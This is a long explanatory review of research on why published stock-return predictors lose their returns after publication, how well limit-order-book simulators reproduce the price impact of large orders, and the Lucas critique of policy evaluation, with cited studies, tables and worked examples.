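Other evidence supports the idea that investors responded. After publication, trading volume rose in the stocks concerned, and short selling increased more in stocks with low predicted returns than in those with high predicted returns. Returns also fell further for predictors that use liquid stocks, which are cheap to trade. McLean and Pontiff also note that the predictors with the highest original returns lost the most, but this is weaker evidence because luck in the original results would produce the same pattern.

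Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, reached a different conclusion about the cause. They rebuilt 72 published predictors, set aside the 12 that worked poorly even on the original data, and found that the Sharpe ratios of the rest fell by 43 per cent after publication. Signs of overfitting were good predictors of the size of the fall. Sharpe ratios fell further for predictors that needed many calculation steps and for those whose good results depended on a few observations. Measures of how easily other investors could trade on a predictor added almost nothing to the forecast.

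But the year of publication was the best single forecaster, explaining 30 per cent of the variation, twice as much as the signs of overfitting added. The fall was about 5 percentage points larger for each later year. Falck and colleagues accept that both explanations fit this. Later researchers may have searched harder through the same data, or traders may have become quicker to copy published ideas. With only 60 predictors and 11 candidate explanations, the study offers little evidence about which matters more.

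The timing of the decline suggests a response by traders. Returns averaged about 25 per cent below their original level over the first three years after the original sample ended, and about 50 per cent below it after ten years. If luck were responsible, returns should have dropped as soon as the sample ended and then stayed level, because, as Chen and Zimmermann note, a predictor's return in one month is almost no guide to its return three months later. Chen and Zimmermann attribute only about 12 percentage points of the eventual 50-point fall to luck and the other 38 to real changes in the market.

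Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann found in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (2022) that returns on predictors the original papers had explained by risk fell at least as much after publication as returns on other predictors. Publication should have little effect on returns that compensate for risk, because investors who learn about them still have to bear the risk. Either many of the risk explanations were wrong, or the return investors demand for bearing risk changed too.

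### Are most published predictors false?

Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016) examined 296 published predictors and argued that most findings in financial economics are probably false. Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023) studied 153 predictors in 93 countries and found that most hold up. Chen and Zimmermann agree with Jensen et al., and argue that Harvey et al. mistook predictors that fail a strict test for false ones.

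All of them use the t-statistic, which is a predictor's average return divided by its standard error. Researchers usually accept a predictor if its t-statistic is above about 2. A worthless predictor has about a 5 per cent chance of scoring above 2 or below −2. Chen and Zimmermann simulated Harvey, Liu and Zhu's own model with 1,168 predictors, and roughly 300 scored above the threshold. About 26 of those 300, or 8.8 per cent, were worthless. Raising the threshold to 2.3 would have cut that share to 5 per cent.

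Harvey, Liu and Zhu wanted only 1 per cent of accepted predictors to be false, which needs a t-statistic threshold of about 3. Many predictors lie between 2 and 3 and fail this test, but in the simulation 81 per cent of them were real. Harvey, Liu and Zhu also used the Bonferroni correction, which aims for a 95 per cent chance that no accepted predictor is false, and it rejected 158 of the 296. That standard is sensible if a single mistake would be a disaster, but failing it doesn't mean a predictor is worthless to an investor.

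Instead of accepting or rejecting each predictor, Chen and Zimmermann's simplest model shrinks its measured return, much as Pav did with Sharpe ratios, but towards zero. It treats the t-statistic as the sum of a true value θ and luck, which has a standard deviation of 1. If the true values of everything that researchers try follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation s, the best estimate of θ is

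θ ≈ t × s² / (1 + s²).

Chen and Zimmermann estimate that s is about 3, which implies that the typical published return is only 10 per cent too high. Their estimate of s is this large because so many published t-statistics are extreme. Of the 207 predictors they rebuilt, 74 had t-statistics above 4. Luck alone would produce a t-statistic that high about once in 16,000 attempts, so researchers would have needed more than a million attempts to get 74 of them.

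Harvey, Liu and Zhu's model assumes that every false predictor has a true return of exactly zero, whereas the other two models let true returns vary smoothly and allow some to be negative. This difference hardly affects the result for published predictors. Chen and Zimmermann calculate that all three models imply a reduction of 10 to 15 per cent and a share of false predictors below 7 per cent.

Comparing the predictors with luck leads to a similar conclusion. Over twenty years of data, the best of 1,000 independent, worthless strategies should have a Sharpe ratio of about 0.73. The 72 predictors in Falck and colleagues' sample averaged 0.98.

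All these estimates are uncertain because nobody has a record of the failed attempts, so each model has to infer them from the successes. Chen and Zimmermann cite later work by Chen that puts the standard error of the recommended thresholds at about 1, so we can't tell from this evidence whether the right threshold is 2 or 3.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a replication. Hou, Xue and Zhang (2020) reported that 65 per cent of 452 predictors failed to replicate. According to Chen and Zimmermann, the original papers had clearly shown significant returns for only about 26 per cent of the strategies tested, so many of the "failures" had no clear original finding to replicate. When Chen and Zimmermann followed the original methods closely, their t-statistics matched the published ones on average. That rules out widespread mistakes but not luck, because they repeated the calculations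 on the same data.

Attempts to predict the whole stock market have done much worse than attempts to predict which stocks will beat others. Chen and Zimmermann cite a study in which Goyal, Welch and Zafirov retested 21 variables that had appeared to forecast the market in real time. Only ten even pointed in the same direction as before. The market has only one return each month, so these studies have far less data than those that compare thousands of stocks.

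### What is left for a large investor

A real predictor may still be useless to someone with a lot of money to invest. Chen and Welch (2026), in *What Useful Alphas?*, updated the returns of about 200 published predictors and separated them by period and by the size of the companies. The table gives the median return per month, before trading costs:

| | All stocks | Without the smallest companies |
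|---|---|---|
| Through 2005 | 0.48% | 0.26% |
| After 2005 | 0.19% | 0.07% |

The second column covers roughly the 3,000 largest companies, which make up 90 per cent of the market's value. After 2005, a large investor would have earned less than 1 per cent a year before trading costs, which would have been at least as large. Chen and Welch cite an estimate that the average predictor lost 0.01 per cent a month after costs in this period, even with the smallest companies included.

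Chen and Welch also asked whether some predictors still work much better than others. If all had the same true return, luck alone would give their t-statistics a variance of 1. The actual variance was 1.09. The best predictor earned 0.66 per cent a month, but adjusting for luck reduced this to 0.06 per cent.

They also say the data can't rule out that every predictor was useless, which seems too strong. The median t-statistic was 0.45 and 67 per cent of the predictors made money, which is what one would expect if every predictor still had the same small positive return. This makes little difference to an investor, because that return is smaller than the cost of trading.

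Chen and Welch conclude that the predictors were real but that investors' trading has eliminated them. Because they split the data by calendar date rather than publication date, their result combines the effect of publication with that of cheaper and faster electronic trading.

### August 2007

Popularity can also make a strategy riskier. In the week of 6 August 2007, many quantitative funds that bought some shares and sold others short lost heavily at the same time, although the market as a whole moved much less. The funds did not publish their positions, so Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy of the same general kind in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007). The strategy buys stocks that have just done badly and sells short those that have just done well. It lost nearly 7 per cent over three days, then regained most of that on the fourth.

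Their explanation is that at least one large fund sold its holdings in a hurry, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage-related investments. Its sales pushed down the prices of shares that similar funds owned, and its purchases to close short positions pushed up the prices of shares those funds had sold short. The similar funds lost money on both sides. Many had borrowed heavily, so they had to reduce their positions too, which moved prices further in the same direction.

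Khandani and Lo had to infer this from prices, but the quick recovery supports their inference. Prices would have had little reason to recover within days if bad news had made the shares less valuable. Earlier competition may have made the losses worse. The simulated strategy's average daily return had fallen from 1.38 per cent in 1995 to 0.13 per cent in 2007, and Khandani and Lo suggest that funds borrowed more to make up for such declines. If a fund had borrowed enough to hold positions worth four times its capital, a 7 per cent loss on those positions would have wiped out more than a quarter of its capital.

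McLean and Pontiff found a milder form of the same effect in ordinary times. Once a predictor appears in a journal, its returns move more closely with those of other published predictors and less closely with those of unpublished ones. A fund that combines many published strategies may therefore be less diversified than a backtest on pre-publication data suggests.

Liu looked for crowding by counting how many strategies of the same type were launched in the same year, and found no effect on the average fall in performance. The count is a crude measure, because ten small products may attract less money than one large one. An average over the first year would also miss a danger that appears only when many investors sell at once. To estimate it, an investor would need information that price histories don't contain, namely who else holds the same positions and how much they have borrowed.

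## Do simulated markets react to a trader as real markets do?

An interactive simulator can estimate how one more order would have changed the price, which a price history can't show. If the estimate is wrong, a strategy trained in the simulator will learn from incorrect price responses.

### How each kind of simulator produces its next order

A replay simulator reads each order from a file of recorded trading. Balch and colleagues replayed an hour of trading containing 86,615 messages about new orders, cancellations and trades, each of which took effect at its recorded time. A replay can show what a small order would have cost against the offers waiting at that moment, but not how other traders would have reacted to it.

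In an agent-based market, artificial traders place every order by following rules. The simplest are "zero-intelligence" traders, programs that submit random bids and offers. The economists Gode and Sunder introduced them in 1993 and used them to argue that a market's efficiency comes from its structure rather than its traders' skill.

Balch and colleagues' interactive market had 100 slightly more sophisticated artificial traders. Each had a noisy estimate of the share's value, chose at random whether to buy or sell, and set a limit price that would leave it a profit. The researchers ran every simulation twice with the same random numbers, once with a large order and once without, and took the difference between the two price paths as the order's impact. The impact lasted, and one reason they give is that the traders were assumed to value an extra share more highly the fewer they held, so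 those who had sold to the large buyer were then willing to pay more.

ABIDES is an open-source simulator in which the exchange and the traders are separate programs that communicate only through messages, with realistic delays. Users choose which kinds of traders to include. In the Santa Fe artificial stock market, which Brian Arthur, John Holland and colleagues built in the 1990s, the traders learn. Each has a collection of forecasting rules, relies on those that have recently been accurate, and replaces the worst with variations on the better ones. Prices stayed close to their theoretical value when the traders revised their rules slowly, but bubbles and crashes appeared when they revised them quickly. A market like this can show how learning might affect prices, but its response to a particular order depends on how fast its traders learn, and it is hard to measure how fast real traders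 do.

The traders' rules could also come from data. Wilinski and Kanniainen (2025), in *Prospects of Imitating Trading Agents in the Stock Market*, trained neural networks to imitate particular types of trader. They tested the method on an artificial market of 1,590 traders whose rules they knew. Even there, the network substantially underestimated how often the random traders cancelled their orders.

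A queue-reactive model has no individual traders. It gives each type of event, such as a new order, a cancellation or a trade, a probability that depends on the current order book. Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi (2026), in *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation*, describe the book with two numbers. One is the spread between the best bid and the best offer, and the other is the imbalance

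Imb = (q_bid − q_ask) / (q_bid + q_ask),

where q_bid and q_ask are the volumes waiting at the best bid and the best offer. They used two years of data to count how often each event followed each combination of the two. The simulator looks up the current combination, draws an event, a waiting time and an order size at random, updates the book and repeats. It reproduced the mix of events and the average volatility of Pfizer's shares. But because the next event depends only on the current book, the basic model can't tell a price that has been steady all day from one that a large buyer has just pushed up.

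Generative models use more of the past, learning to predict each order from the ones before it, much as a language model predicts the next word. *MarS* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) combines a model of individual orders with a model of each minute's orders as a group. *M3* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a model trained on 31.9 billion orders for 800 Chinese stocks. In both systems, a simulated exchange matches the generated orders against the order book. The user's orders go to the same exchange and join the record from which the model predicts the next order, so the model can respond to them. But the model learned only from a history that did not include the user.

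### Why realistic prices are not enough

Developers usually judge a simulator by whether it reproduces stylized facts, the statistical patterns found in nearly every financial market. For example, returns have fat tails, meaning extreme price changes are much more common than under a bell curve. Past returns hardly predict whether prices will rise or fall next, but large changes tend to follow large changes.

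M3 reproduces these patterns fairly well. The kurtosis of one-minute returns, a measure of how fat their tails are, was 20.1 in real data, 29.6 in M3 and 54.9 in a zero-intelligence model.

A replay of recorded market data matches all the stylized facts, because its prices are real, but its traders don't react to the user. Stylized facts describe how a market behaves without the user, so two simulators can match the same facts and still differ on impact, which is the difference the user makes to the market.

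*The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility II* (Maitrier, Loeper and Bouchaud, 2025) describes an artificial market made up of overlapping metaorders, each of which moves the price by an amount that then fades. In the simplest version, this fading made the price wander less than real prices do. Making buying metaorders more likely to follow other buying metaorders fixed this, and so did making the impact of large orders fade more slowly. Either change gave realistic price movements over long periods, but a trader's large order would affect the price for much longer in the second market than in the first.

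Models that learn from past orders can also misestimate how a trader's orders affect prices. Investors often buy because they have good news, so prices may rise after they buy partly because the news spreads. Past orders alone don't show how much of the rise the buying caused. Large investors also split their orders, so one purchase tends to follow another. If a user sends a series of buy orders, the model may generate more buying, because in its training data such a series usually meant that a large investor hadn't finished. But the user will send the rest of their own orders anyway, so the simulation in effect counts that buying twice.

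Generated orders also become less realistic as a simulation goes on. During training, a model predicts each order from real ones, but in a simulation it works from its own output, and its errors build up. Bismuth, Mohl and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading*, measured this in a model of Google's shares and found that the gap between generated and real orders grew 3.1-fold over 500 messages. They reduced this to 2.3-fold with a second round of training, which rewarded the model for producing orders that another neural network could not distinguish from real ones. Overall realism improved by about 17 per cent. After 15 to 20 steps of this training, however, the model began to exploit weaknesses in the other network and realism fell, so they used a separate test to decide when to stop. They suggest that the same method could train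 a model to reproduce market impact, but here they trained it only for realism.

### What a real market does with a large order

Under the square-root law from the first section, the average impact of a metaorder of size Q is

I = σ × Y × (Q/V)^0.5.

Here σ is the stock's daily volatility, V is the day's trading volume and Y is the constant written earlier as c. Y was 0.842 in Tokyo, but other studies find values nearer 0.5. If Y is 0.5 and daily volatility is 2%, a metaorder for 1% of the day's volume moves the price by 2% × 0.5 × √0.01, or 10 basis points. A metaorder four times as large moves the price by 20 basis points.

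If every small order within the metaorder moved the price by the same lasting amount, an order four times as large would have four times the impact. The usual explanation for the smaller effect is replenishment. A buyer takes the cheapest offers from the book, other traders post new ones near the old price, and the price partly recovers before the buyer's next order arrives. Suppose that each order's effect fades in proportion to 1/√k, where k counts the steps since it arrived, starting at one. After N orders, the total effect is proportional to

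1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√N ≈ 2√N.

When the metaorder ends, replenishment continues and the price falls part of the way back. In studies cited in the benchmark described in the next part, about two thirds of the peak impact remains after one or two times the metaorder's duration, and about half remains after ten times. In the example above, the 10 basis points would shrink to about 7 and then to about 5.

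Replenishment also helps explain why prices are hard to predict even though orders are predictable. Since large investors split their orders, a run of purchases usually means more are coming. If each purchase raised the price permanently, anyone who noticed the run could profit by buying too.

Economists disagree about why large orders move prices. Some think prices rise after a large purchase because other traders take it as a sign that the buyer knows something. Maitrier and colleagues argue that the effect is mechanical and comes from a temporary shortage of offers. Part of their evidence is that when they group anonymous trades from public data into metaorders that nobody sent, these still follow the square-root law. This suggests that the buyer's identity matters little. They got the same result in their artificial market, but they had built the law into it, so that result supports only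 the grouping method.

The disagreement matters for simulation. If impact is mechanical, a new trader should have about the same impact as past traders did. If it depends on what others think the trader knows, a new trader's impact could differ, and could change as others learn more about them.

### Injecting orders into generative models

Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, tested whether generative models respond to large orders as real markets do ("LOB" stands for limit order book). They used five neural models, all trained on eight US stocks from 2022 to 2025, and tested them on five stocks in January 2026. The test has three parts:

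1. The model generates orders freely, to show how its market behaves when nobody intervenes.
2. The researchers inject a metaorder of 100 buy orders, spaced so that they make up 10 per cent of all market orders, and record the price after each one. They repeat this with sell orders. Impact is half the difference between the two price changes, which cancels any drift that would have happened either way.
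3. They inject a metaorder of only ten orders, stop, and follow the price for ten times as long as the metaorder lasted.

They ran parts 2 and 3 1,024 times in each direction for every model and stock, with starting points spread over 20 trading days.

The price could rise in part 2 just because the injected orders used up the cheapest offers. To separate this effect from the model's response, Nigmatulin and colleagues also ran a "blind" version from the same starting points. The simulated exchange filled the injected orders as before, but left them out of the information it passed to the model. Any greater impact in the normal run than in the blind one must come from the model's reaction.

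They also tested the measurement method. When they added artificial impact to a replay, the method recovered the exponent to within about 0.11, and any error was an underestimate. It found no impact in an ordinary replay and gave no false positives in 500 trials without impact.

The table gives the range across the five models for each stock. The last column is the share of the peak impact that remained at the end of part 3.

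| Stock | Exponent | Amplitude (Y) | Normal impact ÷ blind impact | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real markets | 0.5 | about 0.5 | – | about 0.5 |
| AMD | 0.66–0.93 | 2.2–8.6 | 5–26 | 0.88–1.36 |
| Nvidia | 0.97–1.15 | 7.4–19.1 | 8–23 | 0.89–1.67 |
| Google | 0.73–1.21 | 1.7–12.6 | 3–26 | 0.18–1.67 |
| Microsoft | 0.63–0.86 | 3.1–8.8 | 9–18 | 0.72–1.21 |
| Electronic Arts | 0.84–1.12 | 12.2–49.5 | 13–38 | 1.18–1.37 |

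Impact appeared in all 25 combinations of model and stock, even though the models had learned only to predict the next message. In each combination, it was at least three times as large in the normal run as in the blind one.

The size of the response was wrong. All 25 exponents were above 0.5, and none of their 95 per cent confidence intervals included 0.5. On AMD, the amplitudes were four to seventeen times the real value. A metaorder moved the price by 17 to 70 basis points, compared with at most 11 in the simpler simulators also tested. The largest amplitudes were for Electronic Arts, the only one of the five stocks that was not in the training data.

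The exponent alone is not a sufficient test. Two of the simpler simulators were replays with a rule that moves the price after each injected order and then lets the effect fade. On AMD, their exponents were 0.73 and 0.76, further from one half than the best neural model's 0.66, but their amplitudes of about 1 were much more realistic.

None of the models showed a credible reversal. On AMD, four of the five ended part 3 with the price above its level at the end of the metaorder. In a few other cases the price fell back, but those models' prices also drifted when nothing was injected. The worst drift was 879 ticks, or $8.79, in a run on Google's shares. A model called GDN came closest to succeeding, on Nvidia. Its share remaining was 0.89, slightly better than the 0.92 of a replay with a built-in reversal, and it failed only because its price drifted by 29 ticks when the limit was 20.

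This part of the test can't detect weak reversals well. On AMD, impact ended at 0.81 and 0.89 of its peak in the two replays where it fades, compared with 0.95 in one where it is permanent. It is therefore clearer that the models don't reach the values seen in real markets than that they don't reverse at all.

Nigmatulin and colleagues tentatively blame the models' short memory. A model can bring the price back only if it has some record of where the price was before the metaorder. The models started from 500 real messages, or 4,000 in two versions, whereas a full metaorder on AMD lasts about 40,000 messages. The versions with 4,000 did no better, but that is only a tenth of the metaorder. Double counting the user's remaining orders could also produce impact that is too large and continues after the metaorder ends, and a longer memory might not fix that.

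Simulators that generated more realistic orders did not reliably respond more realistically to a trader. For Google's stock, the simulators that best matched the statistics of real orders tended to have exponents closer to one half, but for Microsoft's the relationship was reversed. For AMD's, the neural model Mamba3 matched the real orders better than S5-120M on two of three measures, but its amplitude was 7.7, compared with 2.2 for S5-120M. Thirteen simulators, eight of them not neural, are too few to establish a general relationship, but the results show that developers need to test impact directly rather than infer it from how realistic the orders are.

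The benchmark covers one month on one exchange, with one order size and one rate of trading. Nigmatulin and colleagues note that the exponent depends on these choices.

### What a strategy would learn from these errors

A strategy trained in one of these models would probably learn to trade too little. If the exponent is 0.9, an order four times as large has 3.5 times the impact, whereas in a real market it would have only twice the impact. The inflated amplitude further overstates the cost of large orders, so the strategy would reject some trades that would be profitable in practice.

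It might also learn that it can make money by pushing the price. Suppose a trader buys, waits and then sells the same number of shares. Let P be the peak impact of the purchase, R the share of it that remains after the wait, and δ the exponent. On average the trader buys at P/(1 + δ) above the starting price. If selling pushes the price down along the same curve, the average sale is at RP − P/(1 + δ) above the starting price, and the profit per share is

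profit = P × (R − 2/(1 + δ)).

In a real market, where δ is about 0.5 and R is about two thirds, the trader loses 0.67P. With Mamba3's figures for AMD, where δ is 0.87 and R is 1.16, the trader gains 0.09P before paying the bid-ask spread. The trader gains with three of the five models on AMD. The calculation is rough because it applies a value of R from metaorders of ten orders to larger ones. But reinforcement learning is good at finding this kind of loophole, and the resulting strategy would lose money on every such trade in a real market.

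The timing of orders would be wrong too. In a real market, a trader can reduce costs by pausing while new offers arrive. If impact never fades in the simulator, the trader gains little by waiting.

### The evidence for MarS and M3

Li and colleagues report much better results for MarS. They injected metaorders spread evenly over time and found that the orders' price impact followed the square-root law. They also trained a program by reinforcement learning to buy a large number of shares within five minutes. At first its prices were 6 basis points worse than the best standard schedule's, and by the end of training they were 2 to 6 basis points better. But they measured this improvement inside MarS, so the program may have learned to exploit errors in the simulator.

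They then used the simulated trades to look for new factors that explain market impact, such as how quickly the order book recovers. These factors might apply only to MarS, and testing that would require records of real metaorders. According to Zhang and colleagues, the trained MarS model is not public, which makes an independent check difficult.

M3's exponents are also close to one half, at 0.532 for buying and 0.524 for selling. Zhang and colleagues measured them by injecting metaorders of 0.1 to 1 per cent of a day's volume, each split into 20 orders over five minutes. M3 may be a better model than those in the benchmark, and it was trained on many more stocks. But the tests also differ. Zhang and colleagues compared metaorders of different sizes that all took the same time, while Nigmatulin and colleagues followed the price during metaorders executed at a constant rate.

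The M3 test ended with the last order, so it provides no evidence about reversal. It also had no blind run, and another M3 experiment shows why one is needed. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the buy orders in a generated series by 5, 10 or 20, then replayed the series without letting the model respond. The price still rose less than proportionally to the extra buying. Order-book mechanics alone can therefore produce a curve of roughly the right shape, so the exponents of 0.532 and 0.524 don't show how much of the impact came from M3's reaction. M3 and the benchmark are both public, so other researchers could run the benchmark on M3 with some adaptation.

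### Writing the response in by hand

Noble and colleagues added an explicit rule for impact to their queue-reactive model. Without it, the impact of a metaorder grew in proportion to its size and never reversed. The rule keeps a running total of recent trading,

φ(t) = Σ G(t − t_k) × ε_k × √V_k, with G(s) = (1 + s/50)^(−3/2),

where t_k is the time of trade k in seconds, V_k is its size, and ε_k is +1 if it was a purchase and −1 if it was a sale. G makes older trades count for less. When φ is positive, the simulator multiplies the chance of a sale by exp(0.036 × φ), and when it is negative, it raises the chance of a purchase in the same way. After 14 purchases of two units each in quick succession, φ is about 20, which roughly doubles the chance of a sale relative to other events. The extra selling slows the price rise during a metaorder and partly reverses it afterwards.

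They chose the value 0.036 by simulating metaorders until the average price path best matched a target from economic theory. The target rises as √(t/T) during a metaorder of duration T and falls as √(t/T) − √(t/T − 1) afterwards. The simulated impact had about the right shape, but they had tuned the rule to produce it, so this is not independent evidence that the simulator is accurate.

The target itself may be wrong, because impact fades faster in it than in the benchmark figures for real markets. One metaorder duration after the trading ends, the target leaves 41 per cent of the peak impact, compared with about two thirds in the benchmark. After ten durations it leaves 15 per cent, compared with about one half. Noble and colleagues say that their target is only an illustration, and that firms with records of their own metaorders can use those instead. They also estimated the rule from ordinary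 trading data, and found that the influence of past trades faded more slowly over the first few minutes.

Adding impact greatly changed simulated profits. One test strategy traded on an artificial signal that predicted price changes. When its trades had no impact, it earned more the larger the position it was allowed to take. With impact, profits levelled off or fell once the position limit passed a certain size.

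A second strategy bought or sold when the order book became very unbalanced. For this test, the simulator also accounted for competition. In the real data, about a quarter of events came too soon after the previous one to be a reaction to it, since a message takes about 29 microseconds to travel to a trader and back. Many of these events probably came from several traders responding to the same signal at once. The simulator therefore cancelled the strategy's trade if another event followed too quickly, on the assumption that a competitor had traded first. The results show that ignoring impact and competition inflates simulated profits, but neither test was compared with live trading, so the corrected profits may still be inaccurate.

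The added rule could produce too many price reversals. Noble and colleagues note that in their basic model, the tendency of purchases to follow purchases disappears much faster than in real markets. In Maitrier and colleagues' artificial market, fading impact without enough of this persistence made the price reverse too often. A strategy trained in the queue-reactive simulator might therefore learn to bet on reversals that don't happen in practice. The neural models in the benchmark seem to have the opposite problem, with too little replenishment to offset the persistence of orders.

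Users know what a handwritten rule assumes, so they can change the amplitude or the speed of reversal and see whether a strategy still makes money. But the rule includes only effects that its designers already know about. A generative model might learn others, such as how impact depends on recent events, but users can't tell whether those effects are real without real trades to compare them with.

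Developers can combine the two approaches. Maitrier and colleagues suggest joining their hand-written model of metaorders to a generative model of short-term trading. Bismuth and colleagues instead propose training a generative model to reproduce market impact. But if developers train a model to follow the square-root law, they can no longer use that law to test it. They would have to test it on other evidence kept out of training, such as how far prices reverse after real metaorders.

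Firms can also use simulation to learn more from their own trades. The method in *Exact conditional simulation of Point processes* (2026) starts from what happened to a queue of orders during a metaorder, then simulates many versions of what would have happened without it. This gives a range of impact estimates for a single metaorder, whereas the square-root law gives only an average over many. They depend on a model of how other orders arrive, so errors in that model cause errors in the estimates.

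### A trader who comes back every day

All these tests rely on how traders reacted on average in the past. The square-root law averages over thousands of metaorders, Noble and colleagues' probabilities are two-year averages, and the generative models were trained on past orders. The tests therefore can't show how other traders would adapt to a newcomer who used the same strategy every day.

Each of the benchmark's metaorders, for example, starts from a fresh piece of real history, with no trace of the earlier ones. Google's shares generated about 6.2 million messages a day in early 2026, so even 4,000 messages cover only about 15 seconds of trading. Human competitors can compare today's trading with last month's, so they could learn to trade ahead of the commodity index funds. A simulator could get the exponent, amplitude and reversal exactly right and still miss this learned response. Simulated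 markets with learning traders, like the Santa Fe model, can include it, but only by assuming how the traders learn.

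## What is the Lucas critique, and how much does it matter in practice?

Governments face learned responses on a larger scale than traders do, because a new tax rule affects everyone and is usually public from the start. In the 1960s and early 1970s, economists estimated the effects of such rules with statistical models of the whole economy. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that these models could not predict the effects of a new policy, even if they forecast the next few quarters well.

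### Behaviour depends on the policy rule

The models that Lucas criticised have the form

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t)).

Here y(t) describes the economy in period t, such as output and prices, x(t) is what the government controls, such as tax rates, and ε(t) is a random shock. θ is a list of numbers estimated from past data, such as the share of any extra income that households spend. To compare two policies, an economist would simulate the equation with each policy's future path of x, using the same θ for both.

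Lucas objected that θ summarises people's decisions, which depend on what they expect. A household that gets a tax cut decides how much to spend partly by guessing how long the cut will last. If the government starts to set taxes differently, the sensible guess changes, and θ changes with it. Lucas therefore described a policy as a rule, x(t) = G(y(t), λ, η(t)), where λ stands for the settings of the rule and η(t) for random departures from it. The economy then follows

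y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ(λ), ε(t)).

A change in λ alters both the taxes people pay and how they behave, but the old method counted only the taxes. To predict the full effect, an economist has to estimate the function θ(λ), which describes how people behave under each possible rule.

As with trading rules, more data from before the change doesn't help, because even the exact old θ would be wrong for the new rule. Lucas noted that forecasters kept re-estimating their equations and correcting them for recent errors, as if θ were drifting. Tracking a randomly drifting θ can give good forecasts for the next few quarters but almost no information about a policy's long-run effects.

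To estimate θ(λ), an economist needs a theory of what people expect. Lucas used rational expectations, the assumption that people's beliefs about the future match the true probabilities. He thought this approach could work for rules that the government announces and people understand. He doubted that any conceivable model could predict how people would respond if a government changed taxes case by case, without an announced pattern.

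Lucas said that little of this was new. *Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015) traces the problem to the 1930s, when Ragnar Frisch asked which economic relations would survive a change elsewhere in the economy. Trygve Haavelmo and Jacob Marschak took it up over the next two decades. But Marschak expected very few policy changes to alter behaviour in this way, so he didn't think the problem ruled out the usual methods.

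### A tax credit that firms expect to end

Lucas's clearest numerical example is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effect of such credits on US investment by assuming that firms treat every tax change as permanent. But governments often use these credits to fight recessions, and those credits are meant to make firms buy equipment early because they know the credit will end.

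A firm buys a machine for $100, uses it for a year and sells it. The machine loses 15 per cent of its value each year, and the interest rate is 14 per cent (the figures Lucas took from Hall and Jorgenson). The firm pays $114 including interest and gets back $85, so the machine costs it $29 for the year.

A permanent 10 per cent credit reduces the purchase price to $90, but it also reduces the resale price, because next year's buyers can claim the credit on a new machine. The firm pays $102.60 with interest and gets back $76.50, so the yearly cost falls by only $2.90. If the credit lasts one year, the firm buys at $90 and resells for $85, because next year's buyers get no credit. The yearly cost is then $17.60, $11.40 less than without any credit.

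Firms that know credits come and go will also hold back in years without one, since a new credit would reduce the value of the machines they already own. The table shows the yearly cost of the machine under three policies:

| Policy | Year with credit | Year without | Difference | Compared with permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms never expect a credit, then get a permanent one | $26.10 | $29.00 | $2.90 | 1 |
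| One year with the credit, then five without on average | $17.60 | $30.70 | $13.10 | 4.5 |
| Credit every other year | $17.60 | $37.50 | $19.90 | 6.9 |

In Lucas's model, the amount of equipment firms want changes in proportion to this cost. An economist who assumed firms saw the credit as permanent would therefore underestimate the jump in investment by a factor of 4.5 in the more realistic case and about 7 in the extreme one.

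These factors come from a model, not from data on what firms did. Lucas assumed that firms adjust fully within a year, and thought that slower adjustment would probably make the factor somewhat smaller. The jump also overstates what the policy achieves. Over the six-year cycle in the second row, the average yearly cost of the machine is only 48 cents lower than with no credit, so firms moved most of the extra investment in the good year from other years.

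Lucas thought an accurate estimate might be impossible for the actual US credit of 1962, because it would depend on how long firms expected the credit to last, and they had no earlier credits to go by.

### Inflation and output

The Phillips curve is the tendency, strong in data up to the 1960s, for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Many economists thought that a government could use this relation to lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. Lucas built a small model in which the relation appears in the data every year, but a government that tries to use it gets no lasting reduction in unemployment.

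In the model, each seller sees the price of its own product but not the general level of prices. If its price is 1 per cent higher than expected, there are two possible reasons. Demand may have shifted towards this product, in which case it pays to produce more, or all prices may have risen, in which case it doesn't. The best guess is to put down a share

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

of the surprise to demand for the product. Here τ² is the variance of shifts in relative prices and σ² is the variance of surprises in the general price level. Across all sellers the relative shifts cancel out, which leaves

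output above normal = b × w × (inflation − expected inflation),

where b measures how strongly sellers respond to a better relative price.

Suppose that b is 1, w is one half and everyone expects 2 per cent inflation. When inflation turns out to be 3 per cent, output is half a per cent above normal, and when it is 1 per cent, output is half a per cent below. An economist who plots these years finds a stable line, and might conclude that 6 per cent inflation would raise output by 2 per cent. That gain would last only until sellers expected 6 per cent. If the new policy also makes inflation harder to predict, the line gets flatter, because w falls from one half to one fifth when σ² is four times as large.

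In this model we can write down θ(λ). The rule's settings λ are the average and variability of inflation, and θ is the position and slope of the line. b and τ² are structural parameters, meaning they stay the same when the policy changes, so an economist who knew them could work out the line for any inflation policy.

US inflation reached 12 per cent at the end of 1974, and unemployment rose to 9 per cent in 1975. These events helped make the critique famous, but they are weak evidence for it because oil had also become much more expensive, which can raise both inflation and unemployment without any change in how people form expectations. According to Goutsmedt and colleagues, the economists whose models Lucas criticised tested whether people's behaviour had shifted with policy, and generally looked for other explanations.

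### Looking for the shift in real data

The argument shows that θ can change with policy, but not by how much. In *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, Ericsson and Irons (1995) looked for evidence of the effect in every article that a large citation index listed as citing Lucas's paper, and found virtually none. They also tested for it in the demand for money in the United Kingdom, by looking for periods when the variables that people respond to began to behave differently and checking whether the estimated response changed too. It did not, and they report that numerous studies of other economic relations had similar results.

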